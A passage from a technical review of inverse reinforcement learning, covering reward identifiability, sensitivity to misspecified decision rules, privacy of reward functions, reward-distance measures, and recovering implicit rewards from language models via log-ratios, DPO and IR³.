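Rawat and Rust cite economics work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits, so they can be made without choosing between those rewards. That work still assumes that people maximise their utility. If the planner is completely unknown, even predictions about a new environment are unsupported, because the planner could do anything there.

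### When the assumed decision rule is slightly wrong

Most observers know enough to assume a decision rule that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate ask how much error the inference can tolerate. Suppose the observer believes a reward R produces the policy f(R), when it really produces g(R). If the true reward is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and infers some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R*. A weaker standard requires only that R′ and R* have the same optimal policies.

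By the stricter standard, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate an error only in β, and one who assumes the soft-optimal model can tolerate an error only in α. Either error only rescales the reward.

Under the weaker standard of recovering only the optimal policies, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality succeeds with any agent that gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest. Suppose the agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so that it takes the right action 95% of the time in both states. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for each wrong action. The true penalties are 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, but the observer still recovers the optimal policy. A soft-optimal agent, however, can give a suboptimal action the highest probability. The traveller who allows for missed connections may take the direct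 train more often than the faster route, and the observer would then wrongly conclude that the direct train is better.

An observer who assumes perfect optimality cannot tolerate any error about the agent's decision rule, by either standard. If an optimal agent chooses evenly among its best actions, each policy it could have identifies exactly one set of best actions. If the agent follows any other rule but still produces such a policy, the observer will infer the wrong set for some reward.

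### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same policy ordering, to 1, the distance between a reward and its negative. One of their theorems has three conditions:

- The behavioural model cannot detect potential shaping, which is true of all three standard models.
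- The observer assumes a discount factor γ₁, but the agent uses a different one, γ₂.
- In at least one state, the agent's action affects the probabilities of the next state.

Then the observer cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Two rewards that are 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. The theorem holds no matter how close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

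The two-state world shows how this can happen. An optimal agent with γ = 0.5 gets 1 for staying in B, and so it moves in A and stays in B. The observer assumes γ = 0.51. The original reward fits, and so does any version of it with potential shaping at 0.51. With Φ(A) = 200 and Φ(B) = 0, the shaped reward is:

| State and action | Reward |
|---|---|
| A, stay | −98 |
| A, move | −200 |
| B, stay | 1 |
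| B, move | 102 |

At γ = 0.51, staying in A for ever is worth −200, and moving to B and staying there is worth about −199, so this reward explains the agent's behaviour. At the true γ of 0.5, staying in A is worth −196 and moving to B is worth −199, so the optimal policy is to go to A and stay there, the opposite of what the agent does. The shaping was exact only for γ = 0.51, so at 0.5 it leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every arrival in A.

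The observer can't rely on the large numbers as a warning sign, because dividing all four by 200 gives −0.49, −1, 0.005 and 0.51, which fit equally well and look unremarkable. In this example, someone who also plans with γ = 0.51 would get the original behaviour back, because the two mistakes cancel. The theorem also covers true rewards for which the mistakes don't cancel.

A parallel theorem covers errors about the transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose moving out of A succeeds 80% of the time, but the observer believes it succeeds 81% of the time. The observer would calculate that a reward of 190.8 for arriving and −809.2 for failing averages 0.8, when its true average is −9.2.

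Small errors in the policy can also reverse the inferred preference when the agent is nearly indifferent. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stays in B 50.04% of the time if staying there gives a reward of 0.001, and 49.98% if it gives −0.001. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. Requiring all rewards to have a minimum size doesn't remove it, since shaping can make a tiny reward look large.

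These worst-case results show that badly wrong rewards can fit, not that a typical algorithm will pick one. Skalse and Abate point to experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but better models reduced them. Assumptions about the reward can also help. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the theorem about transition probabilities may not apply. If the reward is zero for all but one transition, shaping is impossible, and the theorem about the discount factor may not apply. These assumptions help only if they hold for the true reward and the algorithm considers only rewards that satisfy them. Skalse and Abate warn that even then the inference may not be robust.

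### Beliefs and preferences

Economists face a narrower version of the same problem. They assume that people maximise expected utility but may not know what people believe about the consequences of their actions. Rawat and Rust treat the policy as the result of the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. In the two-state world these amount to nine numbers (four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and one discount factor), but a soft-optimal policy supplies only two.

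Suppose a soft-optimal agent with the original reward, γ = 0.5 and α = 1 wrongly believes that the path out of A is broken. It is then indifferent between the two actions in A and chooses each half the time. The observer knows that the path works and assumes that the agent knows it too. Suppose the observer also knows that staying in A and moving out of B have zero reward. The observer can still explain the agent's indifference only by concluding that moving out of A has a reward of about −0.5, which mistakes the agent's false belief for a dislike of moving.

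The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists can then estimate the beliefs from data on what happens. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. Combined with certain restrictions on the reward, the assumption can even make the discount factor identifiable.

When an agent's reward is known, its behavior can be used to infer its beliefs instead. The rules of professional tennis make it reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this reward, and some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, to infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

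### Trained AI systems

An AI system is easier to study than a person in some respects, because its developers know the training algorithm and can run copies of the system in as many situations as they like.

When we ask which reward the trainers used, the planner is the training process, since it takes a reward function and returns a policy. Someone with the code, the data and the random seeds knows this planner. That removes the sign ambiguity, because training on −R would normally have produced a different system. An auditor could test a candidate reward by repeating the training with it, which would take a full training run per candidate, but still couldn't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy.

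The argument about simplicity also changes for trained systems. For humans, the true pair seemed complex because it contained debatable judgements about which choices were mistakes, but which code the trainers ran doesn't depend on such judgements. A description of the code, data and seeds also describes the trained system, and may be close to the shortest description of it. If so, the true pair is about as simple as the degenerate pairs, and simplicity no longer counts against it but doesn't single it out.

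In practice, observers usually replace the training process with a formula and assume that the system is optimal or soft-optimal. Even knowing the training algorithm doesn't justify this assumption. Rawat and Rust describe an algorithm, soft Q-learning, that converges to the soft-optimal policy with probability 1, but only in the limit of endless training, and real training stops. An agent that starts with values of zero and stops after applying the Bellman equations three times ignores every reward more than a few steps away. An observer may mistake it for an agent with a lower discount factor, and errors about the discount factor are among the most damaging to the inference.

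Sampling more behaviour doesn't justify the assumption either. It gives a better estimate of the policy, but every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward. Only tests in several environments can therefore refute the assumption, and these are much easier to run on an AI system than on a person. A system that passes them is consistent with soft-optimality for some reward, which may not be the one used in training.

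Trained agents can pursue something other than their reward, so identifying the reward doesn't settle what the system itself pursues. For that question, the planner is whatever the network computes between its input and its choice, which the training code doesn't specify. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applies here just as it does to a person.

They suggest looking inside the agent, and illustrate the idea with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. These two rewards are exact opposites, and the call is consistent with both. Her decision procedure could show which one she has. If she estimates her chance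 of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the procedure mean what their names suggest. The variables inside a neural network have no names, so an investigator would first have to work out what they represent.

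## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a simulation, experimenters can write a reward function, train an agent on it, give only the policy to an IRL algorithm, and compare the reward function it infers with the original. Prakash and colleagues used this design to test whether existing privacy techniques keep a reward function secret.

### Policies trained with noise

The techniques aim at differential privacy, a standard that limits how much an output can depend on a small change in the secret input. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

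P[M(d) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) is in S] + δ.

Here the input is the reward function, and the output is the policy together with every update made during training. Two reward functions are neighbours if the squared differences between their values add up to at most 1. Prakash and colleagues set δ to 0.00001, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on ε, the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, switching to a neighbouring reward function can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 10, the same switch can make an outcome up to about 22,000 times more likely. Trainers meet the standard by adding random noise during training, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

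The agents trained on 24 maps of FrozenLake, a test world in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. Half the maps had 5 × 5 cells and half had 10 × 10. Of the eight private training methods, one added noise to value iteration, which applies the Bellman equations repeatedly. Four used deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, and three used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Each method ran ten times on every map at each of nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to infinity (no noise), for a total of 17,280 runs.

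The attacker ran a linear program like the one Ng and Russell proposed, which favours wide margins and small rewards. Prakash and colleagues then scaled the original and reconstructed rewards to the same size and compared them state by state, using three numerical distances and a count of changed signs.

By all four measures, the reconstruction error did not depend on the privacy budget. Reconstructions from DQN policies were the furthest from the original rewards, followed by PPO and then value iteration, although the three kinds of agent performed about equally well. Some reconstructions looked good. On one map, the attacker found a bar of obstacles. On another, it correctly found a rewarding path along the edges but also assigned a high reward to a corner that may have been a dead end.

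Prakash and colleagues conclude that the private policies fail to protect the reward. But the curves would be just as flat if the attack worked badly at every budget, and there are reasons to suspect that it did. For value iteration, the noise had a standard deviation of 2,080 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.21 at ε = 10. Unless the rewards were very large, a policy trained with that much noise should depend little on them. If the attack does no better without the noise, it probably gets little information from the policy in either case. Some of the resemblance could come from the map, which the attacker already knew.

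The repeated runs add less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. In the examples shown, the reconstructed reward for each state had a variance of around 10⁻¹⁹ between runs, which is practically zero. Independent noise should have produced more variation. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the repeats may have used the same random numbers.

The measures have a more basic problem, because many different rewards fit the same policy. Suppose the true reward in the two-state world is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the attacker reconstructs −1 in A and 0 in B. The two rewards differ only by a constant and rank all policies identically, but their L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences after scaling) is 2, the largest possible. A reward of 0.49 in A and 0.51 in B is only 0.04 away from a reward of 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, but the two favour opposite states. The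 distance therefore doesn't show whether the reward leaked.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores potential shaping, scale and constants. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and let M̄ be the average of M over all states. EPIC first replaces the reward for each step with

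C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄.

If the reward was shaped with a potential Φ, a higher Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and M(s) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The other terms cancel the effects of Φ(s′) and of any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

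For the two-state world with γ = 0.5, the table compares three candidate rewards with the original reward, which gives 1 for staying in B. The numerical distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards after each is scaled to length 1.

| Rewards (A stay, A move, B stay, B move) | What the candidate preserves | Numerical distance | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | Policy ordering | 1.09 | 0 |
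| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Optimal policy only | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 0.6, 0, 1, 0 | Neither | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The numerical distance ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order. EPIC ranks them correctly, but it barely separates a reward that preserves the optimal policy from one that makes the agent stay in A forever.

A common alternative is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and measure how well it does under the true one. This can miss differences between the rewards that matter in other environments. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards had the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slipped, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. If the agent could slip, one of the rewards made it worth taking a detour to avoid a cliff.

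Gleave and colleagues also tested adversarial IRL, a method that learns a reward and an imitating policy together, in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. The two imitating policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about the same as an agent trained directly on that reward (−5.2). But new agents trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27 and −31. The learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, measured on steps sampled from a random policy. They were apparently adequate along the routes the imitating policies took but misleading elsewhere.

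The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which steps the experimenter samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage" state, where it gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with steps from a random policy, 0.00005 with steps from an expert, and 0.40 with a mixture of the two. Agents trained on it scored −30.

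In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that EPIC still counts S′-redistribution as a difference, even though S′-redistribution never changes how a reward orders policies. They define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards order all policies identically. One version averages each reward over the possible next states, removes shaping using the value function of a fixed policy, and rescales before measuring the distance. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.86 for this version and 0.78 for EPIC. These distances are harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the candidate rewards correctly.

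### Randomising as far as a reward floor allows

Rangers who want to hide their preferences could make their patrols as random as possible while still patrolling reasonably well. An algorithm published by Paruchuri and colleagues in 2006 does this by choosing the policy with the highest entropy among those whose expected reward is at least a minimum, E_min. But Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who knows such a policy exactly can recover the policy ordering from it.

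They describe the policy by its occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), the discounted frequency of each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in ρ, and entropy H is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. For a problem of this shape, one can replace the floor with a price λ on reward and maximise

H(ρ) + λ[Σ ρ(s, a)r(s, a) − E_min].

With the right multiplier, λ*, this has the same solution as the original problem. E_min is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent is maximising its entropy plus the expected value of λ*r. A policy that does this is, by definition, soft-optimal for the reward λ*r with α = 1.

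An observer who assumes soft-optimality will find some reward r̃ that produces this policy. By the theorem on soft-optimal agents, r̃ and λ*r order all policies identically because they have the same soft-optimal policy. Multiplying r by a positive λ* doesn't change its ordering, so r̃ orders policies as r does. The floor has to be above what a random policy earns, because otherwise λ* is zero and the agent acts at random. It also has to be below the maximum, where no finite λ* is large enough and the policy is optimal.

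In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in A earns 0.25 by acting at random and 1 by acting optimally. With a floor of 0.52, λ* is 1, and the agent moves out of A 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time. With a floor of 0.27, λ* is 0.1, and the percentages drop to 50.6% and 53.1%. An observer who knows these probabilities exactly can still infer a reward of 0.1 for staying in B, up to shaping, and so gets the ordering right. But an observer who has to estimate them would need about 24,000 visits to A before the preference for moving differed from chance by two standard errors.

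Chirra and colleagues also give an error bound for an observer with a limited number of recorded episodes. They count all randomised policies as possible policies, so there are infinitely many, and the bound is of little use because it requires more episodes than there are policies. Their experiments are more informative. An observer with only ten recorded episodes could recover a reward whose optimal policy earned almost as much as the true optimum, even when the floor was very low.

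Another set of experiments gave the observer the exact occupancy measure. The averages were:

| Environment | Correlation with the true reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Cyber Security | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The theorem holds for worlds of any size, so the poorer results on larger grids probably come from the algorithm. It works by matching how often the agent visits each cell, and rarely visited cells have little effect on the match.

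The Cyber Security result is about what two unrelated rewards would give, but it may be compatible with the theorem. The agent chooses which network configuration to switch to, while chance affects how well protected that configuration is. The reward depends on both, but the policy can't reveal the value of something the agent doesn't control. EPIC still includes differences in that value. When rewards depend only on the state, EPIC's adjustment removes only a constant, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between the two lists of rewards. This is why the two columns of the table agree so closely.

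Chirra and colleagues also tested one of Prakash and colleagues' noise methods, a version of DQN that adds noise to the value function. The EPIC distance between the reward the observer inferred and the true reward was 0.58 in random environments and 0.67 in both Frozen Lake and Four Rooms, on small grids. By this measure, the noise hid much more of the reward than randomising did. However, the agent's expected reward varied widely as the noise increased, and in Prakash and colleagues' experiments this method performed much worse than the others. The observer may therefore have inferred the reward poorly because the agent had learned little about it. Chirra and colleagues also show that deliberately misleading behaviour can defeat observers of this kind.

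### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the recovered reward as a short Python program. The model reads recordings of an expert and of a random agent and proposes several programs. Each program gets a score for how well it assigns high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The model then revises the better programs using examples of states they scored badly, and the method keeps the best versions. In some experiments, Sapora and colleagues also trained an agent on the current best program and added that agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples.

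GRACE was tested on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert recordings per task, its reward programs perfectly separated expert states from the others on recordings the model hadn't seen. The next table gives the success rates of agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's program, and with GAIL, an imitation method that had 2,000 recordings per task.

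| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks at once | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Training an agent on GRACE's program can work better than training it on the true reward, because the program gives partial credit while the true reward comes only on success. GRACE's results depend partly on information that an observer with only a policy wouldn't have. BabyAI episodes end when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues labeled only the last state of each expert recording as a positive example, so the labels showed the model which states had earned the reward.

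The model may also have seen BabyAI's public tasks in its training data, so Sapora and colleagues invented three new tasks. The results on these were weaker. One task involved matching the door to the key. On the other two, agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward, so those tasks provide little evidence about the recovered programs.

Separating expert states from others is also a weak test of whether a program is the true reward. One BabyAI program pays 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. An agent next to the target but facing away gets 0.5 per step. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, waiting a step reduces the value of the final 100 by only 0.1, so the best plan is to wait beside the target until just before the episode ends. Neither the test on recorded states nor the success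 rate would reveal this. Potential shaping avoids this kind of bonus.

Such problems are easier to find in readable code, if someone works through the arithmetic. In the program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a comment describes a "bonus for negative feature 0", but the code adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still averaged between 2,106 and 2,143, compared with 2,212 for the true reward.

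### Recovery without a known reward

All these experiments can measure success by comparing the learned reward with the true one, which the experimenters know. Gleave and colleagues note that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest learning rewards with several techniques and seeing which ones cluster together, since a result that many methods reach is more likely to be right. This helps catch errors peculiar to one method, but IRL algorithms that share a wrong behavioural model could all agree on a wrong reward.

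The experiments offer little evidence about agents whose decision rule is unknown. Chirra and colleagues' observer assumed that the agent was soft-optimal, and their theorem guarantees that the randomised agent is. Prakash and colleagues' attacker assumed that the agent was perfectly optimal, although noisy training gives no reason to expect that. To separate the effect of a wrong assumption from the effect of noise, researchers would have to run several observers with different behavioural models on the same agents.

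Success in these worlds may not carry over to much larger ones either. Enlarging Four Rooms from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 cells raised the EPIC distance from 0.29 to 0.52, even with exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour. GRACE can handle more complex worlds, but its programs did less well on a simulated humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

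## Experiments on language models

An observer can examine a language model more closely than most policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing text as an MDP. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with the new token on the end. The observer therefore knows the transitions exactly and is missing only the reward. Anyone who has the model's weights can also compute the probability of any answer without waiting for the model to write it.

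Much of what a trained model writes reflects the text it first learned from, not the later reward. Researchers therefore often compare the trained model with a reference model, which is the same model before reward-based training.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Trainers commonly maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x and complete answers y, the objective is

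Σ_y π(y | x) [R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they drift apart. To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

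R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for R, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum, and the last formula expresses the reward in terms of probabilities that an observer can compute. The term β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward.

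Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 0.1:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.14 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | −0.07 |

The first answer became four times as likely, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14 higher than that of the second, whose probability did not change. The second and third answers are now equally likely, but comparison with the reference model shows that training favoured the second over the third. Someone who saw only the trained model might think the two had earned the same reward.

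The term β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can't recover it from the probabilities. The true rewards might be 0.14, 0 and −0.07, or 5.14, 5 and 4.93. A reward function that gave 10 points less to every answer to a prompt about weapons, including refusals, would produce exactly the same model. This agrees with the general theorem on soft-optimal policies, because the KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref. Potential shaping can also move reward from one token to another without changing the policy, so we can't tell from the policy whether the trainers scored each step or only the finished answer.

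### When the log-ratio is not the training reward

The calculation needs the right reference model. Suppose an earlier round of training on example answers had raised the first answer's probability from 5% to 10%. An observer who used the model from before that round would compute a ratio of 8 and an implicit reward of 0.21, and so would attribute to the reward function an increase that came from training on the examples.

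The formula also gives a reward when neither model was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, note that, under mild conditions, any two models define an implicit reward. For one such pair, they computed the reward that would turn a small version of Google's Gemma 2 into a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, using one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark.

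Training must also come close to its optimum. If it stopped when the first answer was only twice as likely as before, relative to the second, the difference in implicit reward would be 0.07 instead of 0.14. Stopping early would do little harm if it shrank all differences in the same proportion, but reinforcement learning gives feedback only on answers the model produces during training, and the probabilities of other answers change as a side effect. If the trainers use no penalty for departing from the original model, the optimum is to give only the highest-scoring answers, which again hides how much lower the other answers score.

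Even with a penalty, low-scoring answers can become very rare. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 10% of the time would then be wrong about once in 2,450 attempts. Someone who can only collect samples will see very few wrong answers, though anyone with the weights can still compute the probability of a particular one.

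Very small probabilities can make log-ratios misleading, even for an observer with access to the weights. Suppose a meaningless token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while a sensible word's rises from 10% to 40%. The log-ratio is 6.9 for the token and 1.4 for the word, although no reader would notice the first change. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the word a score of 0.35 and the token a score of practically zero. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a model to favour ten words connected with authority. The score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried.

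The weighting makes the largest visible changes easy to find, but the weighted scores no longer estimate the reward. In the table above, the first answer's log-ratio is twice the third's in magnitude, but their weighted scores are nearly the same size, at 0.35 and −0.31.

### From people's choices to implicit rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned the existing formula for the optimum into a training method. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of answers, the trainers fitted a separate reward model to those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty.

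Such reward models usually assume that people choose the first of two answers with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁))).

Only the difference between the rewards appears here, so β log Z(x) cancels when we replace each reward with its log-ratio formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model until the implicit rewards predict people's choices as well as possible. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

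At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.14 between the first two answers in the example predicts that people choose the first 53% of the time. To predict 90%, training would have to change the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a 200-token answer would need an increase of only about 12% in the probability of each token.

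DPO trains a model without a separate reward function, so researchers have none to compare with the model's implicit reward. They can only test whether the implicit reward predicts preferences between answers that were not in the training data.

### Implicit rewards on new answers

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from a language model's internal representation of the answer. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same comparisons with the same loss function.

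In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the others disagreement, with four wordings of each. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards almost always score disagreement higher when the wording was new.

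Razin and colleagues explain this by analysing how one training step affects other answers. An explicit reward model gives similar scores to answers with similar internal representations, and those representations largely reflect meaning. An implicit reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "certainly", even though both express agreement. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, they prove that implicit rewards never get better than chance at ranking tokens that did not appear in training.

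They then trained both kinds of reward on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same kind of chat, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
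| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

After training on chat, however, implicit rewards did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Other comparisons also favour explicit rewards. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found that DPO-style rewards predicted held-out preferences less accurately than standard reward models built on the same network, even when the test data resembled the training data. *RMGAP* (2026) tested how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55% of pairs correctly, while the best explicit model tested ranked 70% correctly. Those two models also differed in ways other than how they computed rewards, so Razin and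 colleagues' matched experiments are better evidence about what causes the gap.

These failures are consistent with the log-ratio identity, which describes a model at the optimum for every answer. A finite set of comparisons fixes only the reward differences between the answers in it. For a new wording, the log-ratio may reflect competition between tokens more than people's preferences. An auditor should therefore be wary of using it to score invented answers.

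A model's probabilities can contain information that never appears in its output. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers to a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, the model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time, yet the model never produced a correct route. Training had raised the probability of correct routes relative to the reference model, but from such a low level that they still didn't appear in sampled answers.

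### Reconstructing a reward from samples

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed a method for observers who can collect answers from both models but cannot compute the probabilities of those answers. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model. They then train a separate network to score each answer, so that the scores distinguish the trained model's answer from the other four as reliably as possible.

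This recovers the log-ratio because, by Bayes' theorem, the probability that a particular answer in a set came from the trained model is proportional to π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Suppose the set contains only the first and second answers from the earlier example, one from each model. Their ratios are 4 and 1, so the probability that the first came from the trained model is 80%. A network that predicts this correctly must score the first answer log 4 higher than the second. Its scores therefore match R/β, up to a constant for each prompt.

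Beigi and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and reconstructed each reward from about 50,000 sets of answers:

| Training reward | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 88% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 86% | 47.8% |
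| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 84% | 45.8% |

The correlation reported in the abstract, 0.89, is the highest of the rank correlations and close to the average of the ordinary ones. Going beyond 50,000 sets of answers or about 100 million network parameters brought almost no further improvement. The remaining error therefore probably comes from limits on what the two models' answers reveal, or from training that stopped short of the optimum.

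The paper doesn't specify which answers these correlations cover, and that affects how impressive they are. In a related test, the reference model's answers averaged 2.15 under the true reward and the trained model's averaged 4.55. If the researchers pooled equal numbers of both, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a score based only on which model wrote each answer would have a correlation of 0.77 with the true reward. Correlations among the trained model's answers to a single prompt would be a much harder test.

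On average, 91% of the answers in the top tenth by true reward were also in the top tenth by reconstructed reward. The expected overlap is about 70% for bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.9. The reconstruction may be especially accurate for the best answers, or the answers may fall into groups with clearly different scores.

The last column of the table comes from a second test. Beigi and colleagues trained the reference model again with the same settings, this time on the reconstructed reward, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the original trained model. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 had no overall preference. The retrained models won 48% of the time on average, but the one trained on the reconstruction of ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives, won only 45.8%.

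Beigi and colleagues compared their method with simpler ways of copying the trained model. The untrained reference model won 18% of comparisons, a model that imitated the trained model's answers won 39%, and a model retrained on the reconstructed reward won 48%. DPO, with the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, won 49.6%. They accept that DPO copies the trained model slightly better, but they want a separate reward network whose parts they can inspect.

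Retraining under the original conditions is an easy test of a recovered reward, as it was in the grid worlds. Training a different model on the recovered reward, or using a much weaker penalty, would be more informative if the new model then gave answers that neither original model gave. The reward was recovered without direct evidence about such answers.

Beigi and colleagues also broke the reconstructed reward down into interpretable features. For a model whose reward favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats. The method identifies such features by comparing how much each contributes on ordinary answers and on 100 to 500 examples known to exploit the reward. It can therefore show how a suspected flaw works, but is less suited to finding unsuspected flaws.

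The log-ratio supports reading the reconstructed reward as a description of how training changed the model's answers. The paper goes further and describes the reward as the objective that the model has internalised.

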